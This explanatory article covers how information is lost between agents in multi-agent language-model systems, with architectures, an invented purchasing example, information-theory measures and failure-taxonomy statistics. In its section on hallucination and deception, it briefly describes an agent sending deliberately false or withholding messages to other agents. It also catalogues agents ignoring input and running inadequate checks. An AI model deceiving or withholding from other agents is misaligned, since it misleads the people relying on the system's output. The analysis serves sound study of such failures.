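# Information loss and partial views in multi-agent language-model systems

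## How a multi-agent language-model system is built and what each agent sees

A multi-agent language-model system is software in which several AI agents divide a task and exchange messages until they have a result. Typical uses are web research, programming, customer support and sorting security alerts. Each agent works from its own body of text, which contains its instructions, the documents it has opened and the messages it has received. An agent seldom reads everything the others have read, so it learns what another agent has found only through a message or a file.

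Sometimes a message between agents leaves out something important, or two agents make incompatible assumptions. Some mistakes are visible only to a person who compares the work of several agents. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "structural secrecy" for a related problem in human organizations, where the organization's structure can keep people from knowing and interpreting what is going on, although nobody intends to hide it. Whether her account applies to software agents depends first on what text each agent receives and produces.

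### Agents, tools and context windows

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. By itself it only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a builder adds software that converts the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this software scaffolding. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

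The loop starts when the software gives the model its instructions, a list of tools and the task. The model then writes either an answer or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for something outside the model, such as a web search or the opening of a file. The software carries out the request and appends the result to the text. The model rereads the text with the result added and writes the next step. The loop ends when the model writes an answer instead of a tool call, or when it reaches a limit the builder has set. Words such as "plan" and "report" are convenient for describing this process. Reid and colleagues use them too, but caution that an agent "plans" only in the sense that its output looks like what a person would write when planning.

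At each step, a model can take into account only what fits in its context window, the text it can read at one time. Anthropic's 2025 research system cut off any text beyond 200,000 tokens. Windows have grown since then. In the developer kit that Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* documents, a builder can set the software to condense an agent's earlier text when it reaches a chosen limit between 100,000 and 1,000,000 tokens. A larger window lets an agent read more, but it doesn't give the agent the contents of a document that only another agent has opened.

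The software usually also keeps a trace, a stored record of what an agent read, wrote and did. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 150 traces, which averaged over 15,000 lines each. Traces exist mainly for the people who run the system. When users complained that Anthropic's research agents were missing obvious information, the engineers could not tell whether bad search queries, poor sources or broken tools were to blame until they added full tracing. The other agents in a run do not normally read these records. Anthropic stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file from the main conversation.

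### One run, from request to answer

Anthropic describes how its research system handles a user's question, for instance about companies that were building AI agents in 2025. The question goes to a lead agent, or orchestrator, which divides the work. The lead agent chooses an approach and saves its plan outside the conversation, because the plan might otherwise be lost when the text outgrows the context window. It then starts several subagents and writes each one a brief for its part of the question.

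Anthropic found that an orchestrator's instructions to a subagent need to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for the task. Early versions of its orchestrator wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's searches on 2025 supply chains.

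The subagents search in parallel, judge what they find, and send their findings to the orchestrator, which combines them and decides whether to start more subagents. Once it has enough, the orchestrator passes everything to a separate citation agent, which goes through the documents and the draft and attaches sources to the claims before the user receives the answer. In the 2025 version, the orchestrator had to wait for each batch of subagents to finish and could not steer them while they worked, and the subagents could not coordinate with one another. In Anthropic's current kit, subagents run in the background by default, and those with a messaging tool can write to other agents by name.

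Such a run contains many handoffs, in which one agent passes unfinished work to another through a message, a summary or a file. According to Anthropic, when an orchestrator starts an ordinary subagent, the subagent gets its own standing instructions, the brief, the definitions of its tools and, unless the builder switches this off, a file of general instructions for the project. It does not get the orchestrator's conversation, tool results or instructions. Anthropic therefore advises builders to put any file paths, error messages or decisions that the subagent needs directly into the brief. Only the subagent's final message returns to the orchestrator. The orchestrator may summarize that message again in its reply to the user, so a document that a subagent has read can be shortened twice before a person sees any of it.

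Other designs pass on far more. Anthropic's kit also offers a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, part of the documentation for its agent kit, describes a first agent that calls a tool with a name like `transfer_to_refund_agent`. The second agent then takes over the conversation with its entire history, unless the builder has added a filter that trims it. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses "handoff" in a narrower sense than the one above, only for cases in which control moves to the specialist. It contrasts these with "agents as tools", where a manager calls on specialists and stays responsible for the reply. The two companies' defaults differ because how much an agent sees is largely the builder's choice, not a fixed property of language models.

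### Why builders split the work

A single agent would see everything, so using one is the obvious choice, and vendors often recommend it. OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent whenever they can. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes teams that spent months on elaborate designs and then found that better instructions for one agent worked equally well. There are still real reasons to split work among several agents.

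The first has to do with the context window. Even before the window is full, a model's answers can get worse as irrelevant text piles up in it. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent that has to look up a customer's order while diagnosing a technical fault. The order history adds more than 2,000 tokens that are irrelevant to the fault. If a subagent does the lookup, the main agent receives only the 50 to 100 tokens it needs. Because the gain comes entirely from leaving information out, Anthropic recommends the method for well-defined subtasks, where the builder can state clearly what to extract.

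Another reason to use several agents is that they can work in parallel. On Anthropic's internal research test, an orchestrator running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running Claude Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One question asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group found them by dividing up the list, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed. However, this is a vendor's own result on models that newer ones have since replaced, and it does not show that dividing the work caused the improvement. When Anthropic analysed scores on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens an agent used explained 80% of the variance by itself. Several agents can together use more tokens on a question than fit in one agent's context window.

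Parallel work does not always save time. Anthropic reports that running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, compared with its earlier agents, which searched one step at a time. But Anthropic also finds that a multi-agent system often takes longer overall than a single agent because it does much more computation, and names thoroughness as the main benefit.

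Builders also split work to give agents specialized roles. An agent with more than about 20 tools often struggles to pick the right one, and some roles need conflicting instructions, such as to be patient with customers and to be strict when reviewing code. A narrow role can also be a safeguard, because an agent that can only read and search files cannot accidentally change them.

A multi-agent system usually costs more to run than a single agent, even though a builder can assign a cheaper model to the simpler parts of a job. Anthropic found that a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. That makes the multi-agent figure just under 4 times the single-agent one, which is consistent with Anthropic's later estimate of 3 to 10 times for equivalent tasks. The extra tokens come from giving several agents the same background,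 passing messages between them and writing summaries at each handoff.

It is hard to tell whether splitting work among agents is becoming more or less common. Larger context windows and automatic condensing reduce the need for it. But Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 5 hands work to subagents more readily than earlier models did, that a subagent can start its own subagents, and that a script can coordinate dozens to hundreds of agents in one run.

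### Three common layouts

In a chain, each step starts from the output of the one before. Willison's *Building effective agents* gives a simple example in which one model call writes a document and a second translates it. When program code fixes every step in advance, Reid and colleagues call the chain a workflow and do not count it as an agent system, though they observe that errors cascade through workflows in a similar way. The builder decides what each later step can read. In the simplest version, that is only the previous step's output.

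In an orchestrator-subagent system, each subagent communicates only with the orchestrator. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends this arrangement as the starting point for most uses. In its example, the orchestrator sends a proposed software change to separate subagents that review security, test coverage, style and architecture, then merges their reports. The subagents generally do not see the full task. If the security subagent finds a flaw that affects the architecture review, the architecture subagent learns of it only if the orchestrator recognizes that the finding is relevant and passes it on. Anthropic calls the orchestrator an information bottleneck for this reason.

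In a group discussion, agents with different specialties exchange frequent messages in many directions, without a hub, to work out a joint answer to a common question, such as the geopolitical, technical and legal risks of some development. Reid and colleagues call this a "collaborative swarm". In the most open version, every agent reads the whole discussion, but when an agent consults its own documents, the others see that text only if the agent posts it.

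Real systems mix these layouts and add to them. Many include a reviewer agent that checks another agent's output and either accepts it or sends it back with comments. Anthropic counts this pairing among the most widely deployed patterns. Some systems give all agents a shared workspace where they can read and write findings directly.

### An invented example: the price of 600 units

In this invented example, a firm wants to buy 600 units of a component and asks a multi-agent system for a recommendation that includes the total cost. The orchestrator knows the quantity from the firm's request. It starts four subagents one after another, each with an empty conversation and a short brief.

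The first, a researcher, is asked to find the supplier's unit price. It reads on the supplier's price page that the price is $40 a unit for orders above 1,000 units and $55 a unit for smaller orders, but reports only "$40". The orchestrator passes this figure and the quantity to an analyst, which computes 600 × $40 = $24,000. A writer drafts a recommendation to make the purchase at $24,000. A reviewer receives the draft and the calculation, checks the arithmetic and finds it correct. The orchestrator sends the recommendation to the firm.

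An order of 600 units is priced at $55 per unit, so the true cost is 600 × $55 = $33,000, which is $9,000 more than the firm expects to pay. A person could still find the price page in the researcher's trace afterwards.

| Agent | What it could read | What it passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The firm's request for 600 units; the final message of each subagent | The four briefs; the final recommendation |
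| Researcher | A brief asking for the unit price, with no quantity; the price page with both prices | "$40" |
| Analyst | A brief giving 600 units and $40 a unit | "$24,000" |
| Writer | A brief giving 600 units, $40 a unit and a total of $24,000 | A draft recommending the purchase at $24,000 |
| Reviewer | A brief asking for a check of the arithmetic; the draft; the calculation 600 × $40 = $24,000 | "The arithmetic is correct" |

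## Partial views and information loss defined

In the hypothetical purchase of 600 units, the wrong total had two causes, either of which can occur without the other. The analyst had a partial view because it could not read the supplier's price page. There was also information loss because the researcher's message left out the condition attached to the $40 price.

An agent's view is everything it can read when it acts. Let Y be the right answer, and imagine an ideal reader that draws every valid conclusion from a text and assigns correct probabilities. The view is partial if further material, held by another agent or available in a source, would let the ideal reader predict Y better. Information loss occurs when a message omits or weakens something that the sender had and the receiver needs.

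### Two agents with one bit each

Suppose agents A and B each hold a random bit that the other cannot read. The bits are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The right answer is "yes" if the bits differ and "no" if they match. Whether A's bit is 0 or 1, the chance of "yes" is 50%, because the answer still depends on B's bit. A's view therefore contains no information about the answer, and neither does B's, but anyone who reads both bits knows the answer. Both views are partial, but no information has been lost, because the agents have not exchanged any messages.

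Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, calls what the pair has "distributed knowledge". *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, 1995) defines a group as having distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact holds in every situation that the members' combined information leaves open. If A holds 0 and B holds 1, A cannot rule out the pairs 0,0 and 0,1, while B cannot rule out 0,1 and 1,1. Only 0,1 is on both lists, so the pair has distributed knowledge that the bits differ, although neither agent knows it. The definition does not require anyone to combine the information, so a multi-agent system can have distributed knowledge of the right answer and still return a wrong one.

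*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives a practical version. One agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the supplier delivered. If they exchange the types, they can tell whether the delivery matches the order. If each sends only its estimate of the chance of a match, both correctly send "50%" and neither can tell. Information is then lost too, because each sender left out the connector type that the receiver needed.

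Chu and Shen tested language models on a larger version of the task that also involved capacity and temperature. Using a standard formula to combine the agents' probability estimates gave 44 right answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications gave 60. Two of the three models had estimated their probabilities exactly right, so their shortfall came entirely from sending estimates instead of specifications.

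### Measuring what a message loses

Loss can also occur without a partial view. If the firm's builder had given the analyst the price page, the researcher's "$40" would still have left out the condition, but the analyst could have read it on the page.

To measure the loss in a message, let H be the full history, meaning everything the sender had read and written, and let M be the message. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, use a quantity called conditional mutual information. In words, it is how much the history would still tell an ideal reader about the right decision after that reader has read the message. In symbols:

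I(Y; H | M) = the average of log₂ [ P(Y | H, M) / P(Y | M) ]

P(Y | M) is the probability that the ideal reader gives to the right decision after reading only the message, and P(Y | H, M) is the probability after reading the history as well. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. Ao and colleagues prove that this quantity equals the loss in score when a reader decides from M instead of H, provided the score is logarithmic. A logarithmic score penalizes a reader for giving the right decision a low probability.

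Suppose a sender has read both bits from the earlier example. If its message is "the first bit is 1", the reader still gives each answer a probability of 50%, while the history would determine the answer. The loss is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. If the message is "the bits differ", the loss is log₂(1/1) = 0, even though it gives neither bit's value. Leaving something out is a loss only if it bears on the decision, so a subagent can cut a customer's order history down to a few details without harm. But if the next agent needs the first bit, the message "the bits differ" loses 1 bit.

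A sender therefore has a harder job when it does not know what the receiver will need. In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent held a table of yes-or-no service decisions and another knew which error code to look up. If the table has 64 entries and the sender does not know the code, it has to send on the order of 64 bits for the other agent to answer reliably. If the other agent sends the code first, 6 bits for the code and 1 bit for the reply are enough. With messages limited to 64 tokens, two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the code came first, and 74 when the table's holder had to send entries without knowing the code. The advantage disappeared when the researchers encoded the table compactly enough to fit into one message.

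### Chains of handoffs

A result in information theory, the data processing inequality, limits what later agents can do about a loss. If a sender writes M from H alone, and a later agent writes Z from M alone, then

I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; H),

where I(Y; M) is the amount of information that M carries about Y. Rewriting a message can preserve information about the right decision or lose it, but cannot add any. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, prove the corresponding point about errors by imitation. An agent with the full history could always write the message itself and then apply whatever rule the receiver would have applied. The best possible result from the history is therefore at least as good as the best possible result from the message.

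The limit applies only to an agent that works from M alone. An agent that reopens the price page or runs a test brings in new information. Ao and colleagues conclude that extra stages improve a system only when they bring in such information, preserve information from earlier stages, or add a check that does not repeat the same evidence. General knowledge can help an agent guess that small orders cost more, but the ideal reader's probabilities already account for such guesses.

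Losses can accumulate quickly along a chain. If each handoff keeps a fact with probability 0.9, the fact survives two handoffs with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and five with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. If the fact is one random bit that settles the decision, and the last reader sees either the bit or a blank, the expected loss after five handoffs is about 0.41 bits.

This calculation assumes that handoffs are independent, so a fact that survived the earlier ones still has a 0.9 chance of surviving the next. Real summaries may not behave this way. If every agent keeps the same prominent 90% of facts and drops the same obscure 10%, then 90% of the facts survive all five handoffs. The survival rate can also fall below 0.59 if each rewriting makes a fact vaguer and easier to drop. The 0.59 figure illustrates how losses compound, but finding out how much agents actually lose requires measuring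 real handoffs.

### Why a full history also has a cost

The inequality seems to favour giving one agent all the information. Tran and Kiela reach that conclusion for systems with equal thinking-token budgets, assuming "perfect context utilization", meaning that the agent uses everything in its context equally well. *PACE* (2026) names the same two conditions, a fixed budget and reasoning that does not degrade as the context grows.

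Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require several linked facts. At every thinking-token budget above the smallest, the single agent was the best system or statistically tied with the best. The margin was often small. With 5,000 thinking tokens, average accuracy was 42.7% for the single agent and 42.0% for a debate between agents. When Tran and Kiela deliberately replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, a chain of agents did better than the single agent. When they only added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead.

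In practice, models often don't make perfect use of the information they have. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested five models on four tasks and found that longer input lowered performance even when a model could retrieve all the relevant information and the researchers had removed every distraction. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025), 4,000 tokens of unrelated chat lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 12% in relative terms, and extending the chat to 64,000 tokens made little further difference.

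The decline varies between models and tasks. *FronTalk* (2026), a test of web programming over long conversations, found GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro fairly robust at lengths that could exceed 100,000 tokens, while Claude 4 Sonnet's results dropped sharply in later turns. Cutting Claude's context to as little as 10,000 tokens improved its results in a follow-up with 12 conversations. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the size of the effect in current systems is uncertain.

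Measured information loss also depends on what counts as a failure. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, arithmetic problems after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model got the number wrong in 5.5% of cases with the shortest context and 6.0% with the longest, but the share of responses without the required answer line rose from 0% to 25.5%. The instruction to include that line was at the very top of the text.

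### The attention tax and the handoff tax

Anchan and Sen combine the two costs in a simplified mathematical model. A task is a chain of steps, and each step adds text to the context. A single agent carries all of this text, so its chance of failure rises as it works. Each cost is the negative natural logarithm of a success probability, so the costs of successive steps can be added. A cost of 0.02 corresponds to a failure chance of about 2%. The "attention tax" at a given step is the single agent's extra cost compared with a fresh agent that starts from a short note.

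The "handoff tax" is the harm that a note does apart from its effect on length. To measure it, a researcher runs the same next few steps twice, once from the note and once from the full history:

handoff tax = (cost from the note − cost from the history) + (cost of the history's extra length)

The last term is needed because the note is shorter, which gives it an unfair advantage in the comparison. The researcher estimates this term by separately measuring how failures rise with length. The tax describes whatever agent is actually running, unlike I(Y; H | M), which describes an ideal reader.

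Splitting the work helps when the attention tax that fresh agents avoid, summed over the steps, exceeds the total handoff tax. Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a handoff note takes 300. They assume that a fresh agent fails on about 1% of steps, a single agent's failure rate reaches 5% by the 22nd transaction, and the tax on each handoff is 0.02. Using a new agent for every transaction then beats using a single agent on ledgers of 22 or more transactions. If the tax on each handoff is 0.05, the threshold rises to 52. On a long ledger, giving each agent four or five transactions works even better because it requires fewer handoffs. If length did not affect accuracy, splitting would never help.

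The numbers in this illustration are assumptions, as are several general features of the model: steps fail independently once length and budget are fixed, longer contexts never reduce failures, and a note is never better than the full history after the correction for length. Given these assumptions, a threshold provably exists.

Anchan and Sen then measured the main quantities with gpt-oss-20b on generated ledgers. Leaving out percentage fees, which an earlier wrong balance would spoil, the single agent's failure rate rose from 2% of steps below 2,000 tokens to 68% above 36,000. From these runs and a separate test of handoffs, the model put the threshold at 10 transactions. The split system, with five transactions per agent, won at all three lengths they tried:

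| Transactions in the ledger | Single agent, ledgers without a graded error | Split system, ledgers without a graded error | Model's prediction for the split system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 69% | 61% |
| 50 | 6% | 24% | 27% |
| 100 | 0% | 11% | 7% |

These results support the attention tax better than the handoff tax. The estimated handoff tax was 0.036, but its 95% interval ran from −0.10 to 0.18, so it cannot be distinguished from zero. The threshold was also uncertain, with a range of 6 to 27 transactions, and Anchan and Sen tested no ledger shorter than 20. They settled the details of the analysis after completing the runs, so the close match with the predictions is weaker evidence than it would be if they had fixed those details in advance.

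Handoffs may well do little harm on some tasks. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that frontier models lose little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when software frequently condenses their context. This condensing is a handoff from an agent to itself, and notes between agents with different instructions may lose more.

### Hallucination, deception and privacy limits

A hallucination is a false statement that a model makes without support from anything it has read. Information loss removes true content rather than adding false content, and an agent can hallucinate even with a complete view. The researcher's "$40" was not a hallucination, because the figure was on the price page. The two faults can occur in sequence, as when an analyst receives no unit price and invents one. An engineer can tell them apart by checking whether the sender's trace contains the missing price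 and whether the analyst's trace contains any source for the invented one.

A deceptive message serves to make the receiver believe something false. The formula for information loss does not account for purpose, so an accidental omission and a deliberate one can have the same loss, and a large loss is not evidence of concealment. A lie can even have zero loss under the formula. If an agent always reports the opposite of a yes-or-no result, an ideal reader that knows this habit can reverse every report and recover the truth, while an ordinary receiver will be wrong every time.

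Builders also restrict views on purpose, for example by keeping medical records from an agent that books hotel rooms. If a record is relevant to the booking, the agent's view is partial and its choice may be worse, but the restriction is working as intended. Often another agent can pass on what the task requires, such as "needs a ground-floor room", without revealing the diagnosis. This is not always possible. In the two-bit example, B already holds one bit, so telling B that the bits differ also reveals A's bit. A third agent that holds neither bit can be told whether they differ without learning either one.

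## What the studies of multi-agent failures have counted

Researchers measure how often agents lose or withhold information in practice by collecting traces, listing failure types and marking which types occur in each run. Cemri and colleagues published one such list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in 2025, and several studies from 2026 use or extend it. In the 2025 data, the types that concern information make up about 15% of all labelled failures. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how they made the list, what they divided by, and which systems they studied.

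### The making of MAST

Cemri and colleagues began with about 150 traces from five open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. Six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading them. The experts used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of starting from a hypothesis, and stopped when further traces revealed no new failure types.

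Three annotators then tried out the definitions in three rounds. In each round they independently labelled five traces, compared their labels, and reworded, merged, added or dropped types where they disagreed. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of judgments on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The 0.88 comes from a small sample and from people who had just settled the wording together, so newcomers to the list would probably agree less. Human annotators reached 0.79 on traces from two frameworks that were not used to make the list.

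Reading every trace by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI's o1 language model labelled the full collection. It received each trace with the definitions and some examples that people had labelled. On a test set, it agreed with the experts in 94% of judgments, with a kappa of 0.77. Kappa is lower because it corrects for chance agreement, which the formula puts at about 74% here, since most failure types are absent from most traces. The model found 77% of the failures that the experts had labelled, and the experts had not labelled about one in six of the failures it reported.

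The collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, covering programming, mathematics and general tasks such as web research. The systems failed at rates from 41% to 86.7%, but they worked on different tests, so the rates can't be used to rank them.

### Fourteen failure modes and their shares

MAST has 14 types, or failure modes, in three categories. The meanings below shorten the definitions that Cemri and colleagues give.

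| Category | Failure mode | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task | An agent breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the role | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| System design | Step repetition | An agent needlessly repeats finished steps | 15.7% |
| System design | Context loss | Recent history drops out, and the agent falls back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
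| System design | Missing the stopping point | An agent does not recognize when the work should end | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason and may lose its progress | 2.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Failure to ask | An agent meets unclear or incomplete data and proceeds without asking | 6.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
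| Inter-agent misalignment | Withholding | An agent does not pass on something that could affect another agent's decision | 0.85% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent has contributed | 1.9% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action does not follow from its own reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the agents have exchanged what they need or met the goal | 6.2% |
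| Verification | Missing or incomplete check | Nobody properly checks the result | 8.2% |
| Verification | Incorrect check | An agent checks the result but does so inadequately | 9.1% |

These percentages are shares of all labels, not of all runs, although Cemri and colleagues describe them as the prevalence of each mode in the 1,642 traces. One run can have several labels, so shares of runs could add up to well over 100%, but the 14 figures add up to 100.05%, which is 100% apart from rounding. Repeated steps therefore make up 15.7% of the labels, which doesn't mean that agents repeated steps in 15.7% of runs.

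*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) recounted the published labels by run. Inter-agent misalignment accounts for about 32% of the labels but occurs in 53.3% of the runs, and 75.3% of all runs have at least one label of some kind. The paper also estimates that about 6% of briefs go off target. That estimate is rougher, because it treats every inter-agent misalignment label as a misunderstood brief. It also assumes that misalignment becomes more likely with each handoff, which only one framework's traces clearly support.

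Five modes concern information directly: context loss, conversation reset, failure to ask, withholding and ignored input. Together they make up

2.8 + 2.2 + 6.8 + 0.85 + 1.9 = 14.55% of the labels.

Almost half of that comes from agents failing to ask. Withholding, the closest match to one agent keeping a relevant fact from another, is the rarest of the 14 modes. MAST has no separate mode for conflicting assumptions, where two agents make incompatible choices because neither can see the other's work.

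### How firm the 15% figure is

The purchase of 600 units shows why such a sum depends on how the labeller applies the categories. The researcher reported "$40" without the condition, which a labeller could mark as withholding. The analyst did not ask whether the price held for 600 units, which could count as failure to ask. The reviewer checked only the arithmetic, which is an incomplete check and falls outside the information modes. One lost condition can thus produce three labels. If another labeller marked only the incomplete check, the run would add nothing to the 15%.

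Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that missing information can look the same in a trace whether an agent withheld it, ignored it or lost it from its context. They also report that some pairs of failure modes with similar symptoms often occur together, with correlations of up to 0.63, and warn that a model doing the labelling may confuse them.

A narrow count of only context loss, conversation reset and withholding gives 5.85%. A wide count could add step repetition and task derailment to the original five, for a total of 37.65%, because an agent that has lost part of its record may redo finished work or drift from its goal. Neither figure is more correct than the 14.55% for the original five, since it is impossible to tell from the labels how many of the repeated steps followed from lost information.

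The share also depends on the model. Cemri and colleagues publish separate counts for two open-weight models that worked on the same 100 programming tasks in the same two frameworks. With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the five information modes account for 22 of 506 labels, or 4%. With CodeLlama-7B, a smaller and weaker model, they account for 243 of 1,381, or 18%. Context loss, one of the five, occurred in 1 of 200 runs with Qwen and 69 of 200 with CodeLlama.

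The share of labels assigned to inter-agent misalignment also varies with the task. In one framework with GPT-4o, it was about 60% on school-level word problems and just under 40% on olympiad mathematics. The share also varies a little with the choice of traces. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 36.94% for an earlier edition of MAST with a little over 200 traces, compared with 32.35% in the larger collection.

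The models in MAST's collection, which include GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. The contrast between Qwen and CodeLlama suggests that better models lose track of the conversation less often. Information problems may still not make up a smaller share of failures now, because other kinds of failure may have declined even faster.

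A rare failure can still do great harm. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found agents withholding information only in the failed ones. They call it one of the failure modes most likely to derail a task. But the evidence is thin, because the rates they report, 5% of failed runs in one framework and 5.6% in the other, could each reflect a single run (one in 20 and one in 18).

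### Labels on newer models

Later studies have applied MAST's labels to newer models, but each counts something different, so their results do not update the 15% figure.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) labelled runs with Gemini-3-Flash, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. Step repetition was again the most common failure mode, but it was also common in successful runs. With Gemini, it appeared in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Incorrect checks were a much better sign of failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Label counts are therefore a poor guide to which failures do the most harm, since a common one may be nearly harmless.

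*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) studied agents that could receive guidance from a stronger model while they worked. It covers more than 1,600 failed runs, each labelled with one main failure mode and any others that applied. On SWE-bench, which tests agents on repairing real software, ignored input became a prominent failure when something other than the working agent decided when it should get advice. Ignored input was much less common on a test of customer-service conversations. It makes up only 1.9% of MAST's labels, but few of the systems in that collection had an adviser that agents could ignore.

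*MAADBench* (2026) uses fixed rules instead of a labeller's judgment to assign each failed action to a failure mode, based on its error code. It also adds two categories to MAST, one for weaknesses of a single agent, such as faulty arithmetic, and one for errors that spread from an earlier failure. Under these rules, the damage from a fact lost early could be counted mostly as spreading error, with very little counted as information loss.

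### Failed debates

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate taxonomy for debates. Each agent first answers a question alone. In up to four more rounds, the agents read one another's answers, explanations and confidence scores and may change their own answers. If they still disagree, a moderator chooses an answer. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, programming and facts that take several steps to find. All the debaters were open-weight models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-OSS-120B.

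Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round. Language models extracted the errors from these longer debates and sorted them by type, and a debate could fall under several types. People also labelled 200 debates, and the automatic labels matched their final labels well, with F1 scores of 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for fine ones, where F1 accounts for both missed and false labels.

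Recovery failures appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, and consensus failures, such as agreeing too early, in 83.4%. These are shares of runs, so they cannot be compared with MAST's percentages. The recovery figure is high partly because the definition is broad. A debate has a recovery failure if, after an error or a disagreement, the group did not find, repair or keep the better answer. Almost any debate that lasts several rounds and ends with a wrong answer meets this definition.

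Pitre and colleagues compared the failed debates with 500 that ended correctly, 91.2% of which also contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in both groups, at 35%. In 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones, an agent held on to a wrong reading of the question after being corrected. The labelling model was told that the failed runs had failed but not how the successful ones had ended, which may have widened the gap, so Pitre and colleagues interpret only large differences. *MASIF* (2026) also found what it calls implicit failures, such as redundant actions, invented sources and misunderstood roles, in 54.3% of 258 successful runs and 75.2% of 1,570 failed ones.

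In 13.5% of debates, at least one agent had the right answer from the start and the group overrode it. A correct minority prevailed over a wrong majority in only 5.8%. Larger teams overrode correct minorities more often, in 17.7% of debates with seven agents compared with 11.4% with three. The share of debates in which a correct minority won fell from 7.9% with three agents to 2.5% with seven. Going from three agents to seven made reasoning errors rarer but did not significantly reduce the overall failure rate.

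Overriding a minority is a different problem from losing information between agents, because the others could read the correct answer and the argument for it but still did not adopt it. Pitre and colleagues found poor information sharing in only 29 of the 3,211 failed debates, or 0.9%. The debate software makes a low number likely because it shows every agent the others' answers. A broader category, in which an agent ignored a tool's result or did not share it, occurred in 300 debates, or 9.3%.

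Information had the largest effect of anything the study varied. The study compared setups that differed in only one respect, using the same questions for both. On two sets of questions that require several linked facts, giving the agents source texts cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. It also reduced the number of debates that ended in premature agreement or kept to a wrong reading of the question. Explicit roles had no detectable effect. A supervising agent made the group switch between answers less, but did not make it right more often.

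The labels alone would not have revealed this. When a group without the relevant text settles too early on a guess, the labeller correctly records premature consensus, but that label doesn't show that the agents lacked the text. No agent had the missing text in this case, so the experiment shows the harm from partial views rather than from poor messages. It also provides little evidence about systems that work through files, a shared workspace or long software projects, because the debates included none of these.

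### Other ways of counting

The debates and most of MAST's traces come from tests that researchers set up. For *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) instead used developers' reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss software. They searched issues and proposed code changes up to August 2025, extracted 1,196 separate failures from 467 of these items in 229 projects, and sorted the failures into 65 types. Finer distinctions are harder to apply consistently, and two people who labelled a sample independently reached a kappa of 0.65 on the type of failure, compared with 0.88 for MAST's 14 modes.

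About 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. The figure was 78% among 50 cases that Li and colleagues inspected one by one. Much of this mismatch with MAST comes from scope, since their material includes single agents, broken tools and changed interfaces. Failures on GitHub clustered at the stage where agents carry out actions, whereas the research literature they examined focused more on planning and reasoning. They caution that this may reflect what people notice and report. Bug reports probably understate information loss, because a summary that omits a condition often produces neither the error message nor the bug report that a crashed tool does.

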